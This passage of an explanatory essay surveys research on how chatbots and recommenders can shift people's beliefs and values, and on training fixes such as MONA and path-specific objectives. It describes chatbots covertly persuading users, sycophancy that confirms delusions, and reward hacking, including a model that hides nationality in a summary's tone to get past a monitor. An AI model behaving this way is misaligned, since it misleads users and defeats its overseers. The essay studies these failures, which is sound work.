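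Each participant then discussed four scenarios with a chatbot that had hidden instructions to lower ratings above 5 and raise ratings below 5. A second chatbot discussed four other scenarios without bringing up morality. Forty-seven participants returned about two weeks later.

| What the chatbot did | Rating before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for a stricter view | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
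| Argued for a more lenient view | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Avoided moral questions | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The stricter row covers only the 26 returning participants who had rated one of those scenarios below 5. Unlike the political effects, these shifts showed no sign of fading. Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing. Teng and colleagues take this as a sign that participants didn't notice the attempt to influence them.

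However, the design has a weakness, because the chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way when people answer the same question again. The control ratings don't rule out drift as the explanation, because they averaged close to the middle from the start. Teng and colleagues report a further analysis that does rule it out, but an experiment that also pushed some ratings towards the extremes would be more convincing.

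The title's claim about "moral values" also goes beyond what the study measured. Someone might judge the manager less harshly after hearing that the relative deserved another chance, but still value fairness as much as before. The effect on how severely participants wanted to punish the wrongdoers was small and inconsistent. The study gives reasonable evidence that a chatbot can change a person's judgement of a particular case for at least two weeks, but it doesn't show whether the principles behind that judgement changed.

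### What happens in ordinary conversations?

All of these chatbots had instructions to persuade. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens without them. It analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude during one week in December 2025, looking for those that could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their values.

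To protect privacy, AI models read the conversations instead of people. A small model first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each remaining conversation's potential for each kind of distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe. The ratings cover potential because a transcript rarely shows what the user went on to think or do. For moderate and severe cases, the model also looked for signs that the distortion had happened, such as the user expressing regret or acting on a false belief.

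| Kind of distortion | What counts as severe potential | Completed cases found |
|---|---|---|
| Reality | The AI confirms a delusion or supplies invented information | 0.048% |
| Value judgement | The user systematically hands moral judgement to the AI | None |
| Action | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 0.018% |

Severe potential for reality distortion was the most common of the three, at 0.076 per cent, or about one conversation in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and 5 per cent of those about health, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software.

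When the AI distorted reality, it often did so by agreeing with what the user already suspected, for example that relatives or the government were spying on them, and seldom by making things up. The user then built on that agreement and returned for more of it, and most of these conversations escalated. In conversations about values, people typically asked whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner was manipulating them, and accepted the AI's verdict.

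The percentages are rough. Sharma and colleagues report that more than 95 per cent of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but on a four-level scale, a model that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". The data also come from one company's product, so other chatbots may do better or worse.

Sharma and colleagues found no cases of completed value distortion, but this result is even harder to interpret because their method could detect a case only if the user expressed some recognition of it in the same conversation. Someone whose values an assistant had gradually changed might not regret the change. The researchers don't take the result as evidence that such changes never happen, and they point out that people can lose themselves in a relationship for years before they realise it.

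### Users liked the conversations that could mislead them

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-ups than average.

In completed cases, users who had apparently adopted a false belief still rated the AI above average. This second set of data did contain signs of distorted values or actions, and ratings in those cases were well below average, probably because the signs often included regret.

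This is a correlation in data from people who chose to leave a rating. It can't show how the same people would have rated a more careful answer.

The researchers also tested whether such preferences carry over into the reward models that developers use. They had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 test conversations and kept the 360 most likely to lead a model to give a problematic answer, such as one that takes over the user's judgement. They then sampled 32 answers to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and selected among them with a standard reward model of the same size. Stronger selection barely changed the share of problematic answers. This is better than the raw thumbs-up ratings would suggest, perhaps because the reward model had also learnt to reward honesty and harmlessness. But it means ordinary optimisation couldn't be relied on to remove the problem.

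### What flattery does to judgement

The conversations can't show whether agreeable answers caused the false beliefs, since people who already have delusions may seek out agreement. The flattering GPT-4o update of 2025 presents the same problem, because no one has followed up a control group. Only experiments can distinguish between these explanations, and few have been done.

Sharma and colleagues cite a study by Cheng and colleagues, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2025), on people's real disputes with others. Talking to a sycophantic model made participants less willing to repair the relationship. Part of the harm falls on the other person in the dispute, who isn't in the conversation and can't rate the answer. An intention to make peace is also closer to a value than most survey answers are, though it might recover once the flattery stops.

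A randomised trial by Luettgau and colleagues (2025), cited in the same paper, found that people readily follow an AI's personal advice but that doing so does not lastingly improve their well-being, so people's willingness to take advice is poor evidence that it helps them.

Another experiment suggests a limit on how far agreement can entrench political views. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports conversations in which a chatbot tried to strengthen or weaken participants' existing views on issues such as housing and immigration. The chatbot reduced their confidence for up to 21 days, but there was no evidence that it could make them more confident. Perhaps people with settled opinions have little room to become more certain, while someone in the middle of a quarrel, or with a new suspicion about their family, may have a lot more.

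### Recommender systems

Recommender systems, which choose videos, posts or products, have adapted to users' behaviour for much longer than chatbots have. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) argues that choosing a recommender also means choosing how its users will change. A system that optimises over a long period has an incentive to make people easier to satisfy. An earlier version, *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021), adds that even a system that optimises only for the short term can cause undesirable shifts, so removing the long-term incentive isn't enough.

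They propose that designers estimate these shifts before releasing a system. Designers would use records of past behaviour to train a model of how users' preferences develop, then use it to predict how an undeployed recommender would change those preferences.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* tests this on simulated users. One recommender was optimized only to satisfy users as they used it, while another was also penalized for shifting their preferences. The table shows how both scored under three sets of preferences.

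| Preferences used to judge the recommendations | No penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Those users had after the recommender influenced them | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Those they started with | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those they would have had after random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

A company that measured only current satisfaction would choose the recommender without a penalty, even though its recommendations were worth roughly nothing by the users' original preferences. The simulation illustrates the danger but does not show that real people are this easily influenced, because the researchers decided how the simulated users would respond.

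Field evidence on that point is limited and mixed. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) notes that large studies have reached opposite conclusions. Guess and colleagues (2023) found no short-term filter-bubble effect on political attitudes, while Ribeiro and colleagues found that chains of recommendations led users to more extreme content. Both could be right, because people can see extreme content without coming to agree with it. Neither result shows whether a recommender has changed what its users want over several years.

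### The missing measurement

No study has yet followed the full loop, in which a system changes a person's values, the person then rates it more highly, and training on those ratings makes the system produce more of the same change. The eight-week experiment was long enough to show a gradual effect, but its chatbot followed a fixed instruction, and the outcome it measured was a policy opinion. The moral-judgement study lasted two weeks and also used fixed instructions. Williams and colleagues trained chatbots on users' approval, but the users were simulated and the conversations were short.

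The small effect of covert argument doesn't settle what such a loop would do. If an assistant barely changes Anna, her ratings will barely change, and training on her feedback alone would have almost nothing to reinforce. But a developer who pools ratings from millions of people can pick up much smaller effects, so training could strengthen a habit that affects each person too little for an experiment with 3,160 participants to detect.

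## Can training be arranged so that a system gains nothing by influencing people?

A developer might prefer not to reward an assistant for changing Anna's values, even without knowing how easily it could do so. Several proposals try to stop changes in the person from affecting the system's later reward. Each works in some setting but gives up something a developer would like to keep.

### Learning from what would have happened

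Armstrong and colleagues studied systems that learn a goal while pursuing it, and they illustrate their solution with an envelope. A system must maximise whatever reward function the envelope contains. If the instruction refers to the contents an hour ago, the system can't affect its goal. If it refers to the contents an hour from now, the system can put in its own note. Their solution is to refer to what the envelope would contain an hour from now if nobody had switched the system on. The system can still put in a note, but doing so gives it no information about what the envelope would otherwise have contained.

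This method can make any learning process uninfluenceable, so that the system learns its goal only from facts its actions can't alter. The designer chooses a default policy, such as doing nothing, and asks which goal the original process would have produced under that policy. In a possible world w, the probability that R is the right reward function is

P(R | w) = Σ P(h | default policy, w) × P(R | h)

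The sum covers every possible course of events h, and P(R | h) is the probability that the original process would choose R after h. The system's real actions don't appear in the formula. Those actions can give the system evidence about which world it is in, but they can't change which goal is correct in that world.

Armstrong and colleagues tested the method in their simulated world, where the money earns a banker 10 points, the stethoscope earns a doctor 1, and each step subtracts 0.1. The ordinary learner adopts the first answer it hears. The counterfactual learner's default policy is to walk straight to the mother, so the right career is the one she would name, even if the learner never asks her. The table shows the average score of each learner's best policy.

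| What the parents would say | Ordinary learner, by its own count | Ordinary learner, by the mother's answer | Counterfactual learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each answer an independent coin toss | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The same answer, with either equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When the mother would say "banker", both learners know this in advance, but the ordinary learner still walks over to ask her, because her answer doesn't count until the learner hears it. When the parents' answers are independent, the ordinary learner asks the father because he is closer, and half the time he disagrees with the mother. The comparison favours the counterfactual learner by design, since the default policy makes the mother's answer the standard. The experiment shows that the method prevents pointless and evasive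 behaviour, but not that the mother is the right person to ask.

A designer might settle for an unriggable process, in which the system can't shift the goal it expects to end up with. Armstrong and colleagues' theorem shows that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable equivalent, because there are usually more possible worlds than courses of events, which leaves enough freedom to assign a goal to each world so that the averages match. The theorem is limited support for settling, since matching averages also mean identical best policies. The chess agent that swaps its goals and then loses on purpose would do the same under the equivalent process, even though that process meets the stricter definition. So a designer also has to check that the facts the system learns from are ones people care about.

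The drawback of the counterfactual method is that people can't freely correct the system later. If they can change its goal while it runs, it can usually influence how they change it, and Armstrong and colleagues conclude that such a process will almost certainly be riggable. The designer therefore has to define many things in advance, including what counts as a "parent" and as "asking" one.

For the health assistant, the developer would have to estimate what Anna would value if she had never used it. Nobody can observe that, and the estimate would probably get worse with every month of use. The estimate would also exclude anything worthwhile she had learnt from the assistant. The default could instead be an assistant that gives only neutral facts, but then somebody would have to decide which facts are neutral.

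Fixing the goal prevents the system from changing it, but doesn't remove every reason to influence Anna. An assistant whose goal is to keep her active at eighty might still frighten her into taking her tablets.

### How far ahead should training look?

A simpler idea is to stop rewarding effects that take a long time to appear. Carroll and colleagues identify three ways the length of the planning horizon affects the incentive to influence people, and only two of them are reasons to keep it short.

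Suppose the health assistant would need 30 conversations to change what Anna cares about. Her ratings would average 0.6 during that time instead of the usual 0.8, because she dislikes the pressure, and 0.9 afterwards. If training counts only 20 conversations, the assistant can't complete the change. If it counts 60, the assistant can complete the change but ends up with a lower total rating, because it loses 6 points during the change and gains only 3 afterwards. The change raises the total only if training counts more than 90 conversations.

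As with Bob and the conspiracy theories, a lasting improvement in the ratings eventually outweighs a one-off loss. Carroll and colleagues' theorem about long horizons assumes that the system's influence has predictable effects and that the system couldn't get equally high ratings without it. The theorem wouldn't apply if the assistant could also raise Anna's average to 0.9 by giving better answers.

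But a short horizon can also hide the harm that influence does. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait. Suppose a recommender shows one article a day. An honest headline gets 8 clicks and a misleading one gets 10, but after one misleading headline readers lose trust and every later article gets only 5. A recommender that maximizes each day's clicks separately will choose clickbait and get 55 clicks over ten days, instead of the 80 it would get from honest headlines. One that maximizes the ten-day total will choose honest headlines until the last day, when there are no later clicks to lose. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

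The incentive to influence people can appear and then disappear as the horizon grows. In one constructed example, influencing the person loses 10 points in each of the first two steps and then gains 9, 8, 7 and so on, while leaving the person alone gains 1 point per step. Influence is the best policy only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps, so a developer who shortened the horizon from 20 steps to 10 as a precaution would create the incentive.

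Even the shortest possible horizon does not solve the problem for chatbots, because an answer can change people's judgement before they rate it. The chatbots trained by Williams and colleagues learnt to encourage harmful behaviour in conversations of only one or two exchanges.

### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

A system that considers only the next step may be useless for tasks that require planning. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose to get the foresight from an overseer instead. MONA stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, and it changes what each action earns:

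ordinary reinforcement learning: reward now + expected later rewards

MONA: reward now + overseer's approval now

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much a step will help with the rest of the task, made without seeing what the step leads to. Suppose the health assistant praises a life free of medical fuss in January, and this makes Anna rate it more generously in June. Ordinary training over that period could give the January answer credit for the June ratings. Under MONA, the January answer is scored only on what the overseer thinks of it in January. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, though it still has an incentive to control the approval it is about to receive.

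Researchers tested MONA in three settings. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. It was rewarded for writing correct tests, but not for covering the whole problem. Under ordinary training, the model learnt to write correct but very simple tests that made the second step easy. It earned a higher reward than the MONA model, but its programs did worse on a separate set of good tests. The two models received the same feedback at each step, so the only difference was whether the reward for the program also counted towards the step of writing the tests.

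The second setting shows why it isn't enough to monitor each step. A model had to summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan using only its summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow did so only 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised references to nationality. With ordinary training, the model rarely triggered the monitor, but it learnt to describe the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and to use that tone in its decision. With MONA, nationality had no effect on the decisions, and the model scored about as well as it could without that information.

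In the third, an agent on a small grid is meant to push one box into a hole. It can get more reward by blocking a camera with one box and then pushing both in. In Farquhar and colleagues' released data for a neural-network version, ordinary training ended with the agent using this trick 91.5 per cent of the time, while the agent trained with MONA never used it and did the task as intended 99.9 per cent of the time.

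MONA's safety depends on where the approval comes from. If an overseer waits to see the outcome before approving, the system has a reason to influence that outcome. When Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's opinion of a loan summary with the decision a fixed copy of the model would make after reading it, the hidden signals came back. The copy responded to the summary's tone, so including that tone won approval.

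This limits what MONA can achieve. In theory, it finds the best possible policy if the overseer's approval is perfect, and it does at least as well as an expert if the approval reflects how well that expert would do from each point on. In practice, it won't learn a good strategy whose value the overseer can't see. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, that baffled top players and turned out to be brilliant. They wrote in January 2025 that AI systems at the time probably didn't need MONA, and presented it as preparation for much more capable ones.

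Good approval may also be hard to supply. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced the exact approval in the grid experiment with simple classifiers that learnt it from examples. The best agent trained this way never blocked the camera, but it did the task as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most of the results come from single runs. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat, so the result doesn't show that learnt approval is safe.

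None of these experiments included a person the system could influence. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA can't prevent sycophancy, because a flattering answer earns its reward in a single step. MONA would help most against manipulation that is rewarded much later, but nobody has yet shown a chatbot learning this from real users. The flattery that reached ChatGPT's users in 2025 could have earned a thumbs-up immediately.

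### Leaving out reward that flows through the person

A developer could let a system plan ahead without counting any reward it gains by changing the person. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call a part of the world, such as a person's values, delicate if it is hard to say what state it should be in and deliberately manipulating it can easily do harm. Their method scores an action by the reward it would bring if the delicate part developed as it would have after some default action, while the rest of the world responded to the action being scored.

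Suppose Anna, by her original values, would rate candid advice at 7 and easygoing advice at 5. One easygoing answer would change her values enough that she would rate the next one at 10. Over two conversations, easygoing advice earns 15 points and candid advice earns 14, so ordinary training favours changing her values. The path-specific score uses the values she would have had with a neutral assistant. Each easygoing answer then earns 5, for a total of 10, so training favours candid advice, which still earns 14.

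In the paper's example, an agent is hurrying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. The path-specific agent calculates its reward as if the person were still there, so it gains nothing by pushing them and takes the long path. It isn't trying to keep people out of the river, though, so if the person falls in by accident, it takes the short path.

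That indifference is a weakness when the system can cause harm as a side effect. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt tested their method on a simulated recommender whose users became more interested in whatever topics it showed them. Leaving out the reward from changed preferences slowed the drift in preferences without noticeably reducing accuracy, but did not stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift. An accurate recommender shows people more of what they already like, which in this simulation strengthens the preference whether or not the system gains from it.

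The method therefore needs the delicate part to be stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it seldom do harm. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt suggest that political views may be fairly stable, because people already encounter pressure from many directions. But they also note that the content a user finds most interesting might happen to be content that would radicalise them. They show that counterfactual learning and several other earlier proposals are special cases of their approach, so the same condition applies to those methods.

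The causal model is hard to supply because the developer has to know what would happen if Anna's health and habits responded to the easygoing advice while her values responded to neutral advice. No trial on real patients can show this, since each patient gets one kind of advice or the other. Beyond a single step, experiments generally can't identify these effects without further assumptions. The developer can calculate them in a simulator, but the result is only as accurate as its model of how people change.

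The developer also has to decide what the delicate part includes. If it includes Anna's beliefs, the assistant gains nothing by teaching her that high blood pressure can do damage without causing symptoms, but if it doesn't, the assistant can still gain by telling her something false. To avoid both problems, the developer would need to separate learning from deception in the model and measure Anna's state of mind well enough to apply the distinction.

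Farquhar, Carey and Everitt acknowledge these problems. Their method seems most practical where the delicate part is easy to isolate, as it is with the program that calculates a reward. A person's values are much harder to separate from everything else an assistant affects.

### Giving raters better information

The remaining approach is to improve the judgement that supplies the reward. If the health assistant cites an invented study, a second AI could search for the study and tell Anna that it doesn't exist. In a debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a person chooses between them, so each system can gain by exposing the other's mistakes. Researchers call such methods scalable oversight, because they are meant to let people supervise work they couldn't check alone.

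Better information should help raters make fewer mistakes. In the study by Wen and colleagues, for example, a critic that found the relevant sentence could have helped raters who had no time to read the whole passage. If raters caught more of a system's errors, that would also remove much of the reward for making those errors convincing.

That depends on raters being able to recognise good criticism. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, people who discussed politics with an AI were bad at noticing when it gave them false information. A critic trained to win raters' approval could exploit the same weakness. Debate helps only if an accurate objection is usually easier to make convincing than a false one, and that may vary by subject. Farquhar and colleagues think all existing proposals for scalable oversight work only up to a point. They still recommend combining such methods with MONA,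 so that MONA removes the reward for long schemes and better-informed raters deal with bad individual steps.

Reducing sycophancy can conflict with removing the incentive to influence people. Farquhar and colleagues discuss a proposal by Liang and colleagues to reduce sycophancy by showing raters a simulation of an answer's consequences. Anna might give false reassurance a low rating if she could first see its simulated effect on her health. But when feedback depends on outcomes, the system again has an incentive to shape those outcomes, as the experiment with the loan summaries showed. Farquhar and colleagues would rather have raters judge an answer by what they expect it to lead to, with as much help as possible.

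None of this, by itself, stops a change in values. If the assistant has already led Anna to care less about her later years, she will still prefer the easygoing answers even if a critic corrects every medical error in them. Carroll and colleagues make the problem as easy as possible by assuming that the designer knows all of a person's possible reward functions and how the AI would affect them. Even then, what the AI should do can differ from one reward function to another.

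Assistance could at least make the change visible. A critic with access to the old conversations could show Anna how her priorities had shifted since January and which answers had encouraged the shift. If she objected, the developer could remove those answers from the training data. But she might instead say that she worries less now and is glad, and she would be judging by values the assistant had helped to form.

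## If values can be changed, which values should an AI serve?

The assistant can influence what Anna approves of, so a developer who wants it to serve her values has to decide whether to use the values she started with, the ones she has now, or some others. This question arises even if the assistant only tries to give her what she wants.

### Could a helpful AI corrupt the values it serves?

In 2018 the computer engineer Wei Dai argued that an AI aligned with a person could still corrupt that person's values. Dai compared human values to an image classifier, which works well on photographs like those it learnt from but can give absurd answers about unfamiliar ones. People can also fool a classifier with adversarial examples, which are inputs slightly altered for that purpose. Human values developed in a limited range of circumstances too, and Dai saw no reason to expect them to work outside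 it. The range of situations in which people judge sensibly may be small, and it is hard to say where it ends.

An AI could, without meaning any harm, put people in situations their values haven't prepared them for. It might give them so much power so quickly that their moral thinking couldn't keep up, or invent entertainment far harder to resist than today's video games and social media. It might also, at their request, produce moral arguments that were wrong but extremely persuasive. Searching for whatever a person likes most amounts to searching for flaws in that person's values, just as optimising against a reward model finds flaws in the score. This resembles the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, with human judgement in place of the reward model. Suppose a future assistant offers Anna a treatment that would permanently remove all concern about her health. She has never faced a choice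 like this, and her answer might depend mostly on how the assistant describes it.

One critic asked how a person's values could be wrong. If those values are the standard the AI has to meet, there seems to be nothing else to compare them with. Somebody facing an alien choice might be indifferent, and an argument that persuaded them might change their beliefs but not their values. Dai replied that responses to situations far outside a person's experience may not count as real values. A value that someone learnt as a child, or can defend with good reasons, seems less arbitrary than one caused by a cosmic ray hitting their brain, and a reaction to a very strange situation seems more like the value caused by the cosmic ray. If so, an AI shouldn't optimise for that reaction. But it would need to know which responses reflect a person's real values, and Dai had no formal definition.

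Another reply was that people can reason. Their quick intuitions about strange situations are probably unreliable, but explicit reasoning has worked in environments very unlike those humans evolved in, whereas image classifiers fail on pictures very close to their training data. This difference weakens the analogy. Dai answered that reasoning probably has its own adversarial examples, such as persuasive bad arguments. Intuition can catch some of these, but not when a person wants the conclusion to be true.

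A third critic thought the problem was unsolvable if people can never recognise that their values have misfired, and harmless if they can, because an AI that understood them well would recognise it too. The critic overlooked the possibility that people would recognise the failure only later, or only in calm conditions they no longer have.

Some researchers accepted the problem but thought it could wait. They reasoned that if developers improved safety gradually as AI became more capable, they could leave the hardest questions to later reasoners with better tools. Waiting seems sensible for most unsolved problems, but here it could damage the judgement of the people who are supposed to find the answer. Dai expected AI to advance technology faster than it advanced moral understanding.

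Even an AI that knew about the danger could influence a person by asking for guidance. For example, asking Anna whether she would like to worry less about being eighty might give her the idea. But an AI that avoided every such risk could hardly act at all.

Other people's AI systems might also corrupt values on purpose, and Dai thought this would be easier than preventing it. A manipulator can measure success by checking whether the target has adopted the desired values. It is much harder for a defender to distinguish manipulation from useful information. People who are certain of their values could tell their AI to block any message that might change them, but people who think they still have something to learn can't do that.

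### The same numbers, two different stories

Even in familiar situations, a person's earlier and later selves can disagree about what the AI should do. Carroll and colleagues call a case normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have.

For example, suppose Bob assigns zero value to being left alone, both before and after he becomes a conspiracy theorist. Ten exposures to conspiracy theories are then worth −1,000 by his original values and +1,000 by his values as a conspiracy theorist. The best policy is never to show him the material if the AI serves his original values, and always to show it if the AI serves the later ones.

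Most people would probably side with the original Bob. But Carroll and colleagues also describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling through bad news on her couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want. Once she has exercised, she feels energetic and wants the nudges to continue, even for times when she is tired and would object. The states, actions and ratings are the same as in Bob's case, but the AI's influence now looks more like encouragement than manipulation.

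Any rule that uses only the numbers must treat the two cases alike, so it can't be right about both if the right policy is to leave Bob alone and nudge Diana. It isn't obvious that the trainer should nudge Diana, since she may have good reasons to want some peace. Carroll and colleagues leave that question open.

The model omits facts that distinguish the cases, such as whether the person asked for help or whether the AI told the truth. A richer model could include them, but a developer would have to know which facts matter and collect them for every kind of influence the system might have. A social media company, for example, would need to do this for users' choices of hobbies, holidays and political parties at once.

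### Eight answers to the question of whose ratings count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, each with a different answer to whose ratings the AI should maximise. They test these objectives on Bob and several other people, including Derek, whom they adapt from an example by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy, but he does nothing about it. His AI assistant could motivate him to start, but he would then dislike the life and no longer want it.

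The table shows what the best policy under each objective would do if, at the start, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories and Derek has his ambition.

| Objective | Whose ratings count | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person at each moment | Show him the theories | Leave him alone |
| Final | The person at the end | Show him the theories | Encourage him, then stop at the last step |
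| Initial | The person at the start | Leave him alone | Encourage him |
| Natural-shift | The person as they would have developed without the AI | Leave him alone | Encourage him |
| Constrained | The person at each moment, but the AI must not alter how they develop | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |
| Myopic | The person now, counting only the next step | Leave him alone | Encourage him |
| Privileged | One version of the person, which the designer chooses | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
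| Every self | All versions, each of which must do at least as well as without the AI | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |

*Real-time ratings* are appealing because the person living through a moment seems best placed to judge it. An AI maximizing them would not make Derek an unhappy poet, since he would rate each step of that life at −10. But it would turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, because his later enthusiasm would soon outweigh his initial objection. Recommender systems trained on clicks use roughly this objective.

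A defender might accept the result and say that Bob gains more than he loses. This assumes that the two Bobs' ratings are on the same scale and that the value of a life is the sum of its moments. Philosophers dispute both assumptions. Or the defender might say that −100 must not be low enough, because Bob would rate a truly terrible change low enough to outweigh everything afterwards. But the converted Bob could respond by raising his own ratings, the original Bob could lower his again, and this could continue forever.

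Real-time ratings can also fail when every version of a person agrees on what is best. Suppose Bob always prefers being left alone, but exposure makes him a more generous rater. At first he gives 1 point for being left alone and 0 for exposure. After his first exposure, he gives 10 and 9. Over three steps, leaving him alone earns 3 points and exposing him at each step earns 18.

*Final ratings* rely on hindsight, since people are often better at judging an experience once it is over. But this objective ignores what they thought beforehand, so the AI has even more freedom to change their values. The AI can benefit from influencing Bob in a single step, as it can with chatbot users who rate an answer after reading it. With Derek, the best policy under this objective is to encourage him to write poetry until the last step and then stop. His old ambition then returns, and he approves of all the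 poetry, although he disliked writing it.

Scoring an AI by a person's *initial ratings* can still lead it to keep that person as they are. This is true even though the incentive to influence them seems to be gone, since later changes in the person no longer affect the score. If Bob were already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learnt his preferences, it would keep showing him conspiracy material, and would convert him back if he changed his mind. Asking him again later might not help, because by then he would ask for more of it.

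Carroll and colleagues give a more everyday example, using a version of the cooperative cooking game Overcooked in which players come to like whichever task they do. A player who at first cares only about delivering finished soups might try putting an onion in a pot. A robot maximising that player's initial preferences would block the way to the pot, even if using the onion would raise the team's score, because the player might come to like putting onions in pots.

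The same objective can also change people, as it does with Derek. In another example, a man drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always falls one unit short of his target. The AI frightens him about dehydration until he aims for three. He now drinks two, the amount he originally wanted, but he is anxious and disappointed, and he rates his situation at −5, down from −1.

*Natural-shift ratings* let a person's standards develop as they would have without the AI. The path-specific method of Farquhar, Carey and Everitt works similarly. The natural-shift objective avoids holding people to their old opinions, but natural development isn't always good, and the AI gets no credit for helping someone improve on it. The objective also doesn't protect Derek, because he would have gone on wanting to be a poet without the AI. The AI therefore satisfies that ambition by turning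 him into someone who hates the result.

*Myopic ratings* have the same problem in Derek's case, because his present self approves of the next step towards poetry. Whether this is a problem is a matter of judgement. Carroll and colleagues label encouragement the wrong policy for him, but they say readers may disagree, and some people think a great ambition is worth years of unhappiness.

*Privileged ratings* would solve the problem if the designer could identify the right version of the person. One old idea is to ask what somebody would want if they were fully informed, calm and impartial. No real person is ever in that condition, so nobody could collect such ratings. Inferring them from ordinary feedback requires knowing which parts of the feedback are mistakes, and in general behaviour alone can't reveal that. Dai suggested learning from real people in safe, familiar surroundings instead.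 A critic preferred learning from people who have to live with the consequences, rather than from people who reason about those consequences from a distance.

The last two objectives address influence more directly. *Constrained ratings* allow the AI to do only what leaves the person's development unchanged. In most of the examples that means doing nothing, and it rules out helpful influence as well as harmful. The *every-self* objective is more flexible. It first rules out any policy that some possible version of the person would rate below having no AI. Of the policies that remain, it then rules out any policy if another is at least as good for every version and better for at least one.

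This test also leaves only inaction for Bob and Diana, because the original Bob and the tired Diana can each veto anything else. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if no action passes the test, designers should reconsider whether to build the system.

They describe the objective as overly cautious, but it can also be quite permissive. Suppose Anna would rate a year with or without the assistant as follows:

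| | By her original values | By the values easygoing advice would give her |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 3 | 3 |
| Candid advice | 7 | 4 |
| Easygoing advice | 5 | 10 |

Both kinds of advice pass the first test because they are better than nothing by both standards. They also pass the second, because each is better than the other by one of the standards. The objective therefore lets the assistant change what Anna cares about, even though her original self would have preferred candid advice.

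The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has proposed taking a weighted average of the values of a person's past, present and future selves, as *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* explains. For Anna, candid advice scores highest only if her original values get more than 75 per cent of the weight. Someone still has to choose the weights and assume that 10 points mean the same to both versions of Anna.

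### What would make a change of values legitimate?

All eight objectives score a change by how various versions of a person would rate it. Nora Ammann has proposed looking instead at how the change came about. According to Ammann's *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. An assistant that kept Anna's values fixed for life would also harm her. Ammann's 2023 workshop paper, *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, bases the argument on the claim that values can change and that AI is increasingly able to affect how they do.

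Ammann compares people who come to love jazz. One is bored by it but suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening carefully and going to concerts. Another joins a cult that worships jazz and uses psychological pressure and drugs to make its members love it. They end up with the same taste, but most people would object only to what the cult did. Ammann argues that this is because the first listener chose the process and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it.

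A third person watches whatever a video recommender suggests, sees a lot of jazz and becomes obsessed with it. Nobody forced this on them, but they didn't go looking for it either, and an app designed to be habit-forming may have made it harder to stop. Ammann considers this case neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate. Anna's case is similar. She asked the assistant for advice about tablets, not for help deciding how much to care about her old age.

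This account adds some of what was missing from the numbers about Bob and Diana. If Diana signed up for the trainer and can switch it off whenever she likes, she has a good deal of control over how it changes her, much more than Bob had if the AI simply started showing him conspiracy theories. Ammann presents self-determination as a starting point and doesn't claim that it covers every case.

Philosophers who write about manipulation often emphasise a different feature, that the influence is hidden. By that standard, an assistant that quietly steered Anna towards easygoing answers would be manipulative. But cults can be open about what they want from their members, and people pick up harmless tastes from their friends without noticing. Telling Anna that the assistant might influence her also wouldn't necessarily give her more control over that influence.

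Consent has limits too. L. A. Paul's work on transformative experience concerns events, such as becoming a parent, that change what people care about and teach them things they couldn't have learnt otherwise. Nobody can give fully informed consent to such a change, because they would need to know some of those things beforehand. Agnes Callard's account of aspiration suggests how the change can still be reasonable. The jazz listener had a vague sense that the music was worth loving, and he acted on it before he could properly explain why. A designer can look for that kind of sense before the change happens, which is useful because approval afterwards proves little, since cult members also approve of their new values.

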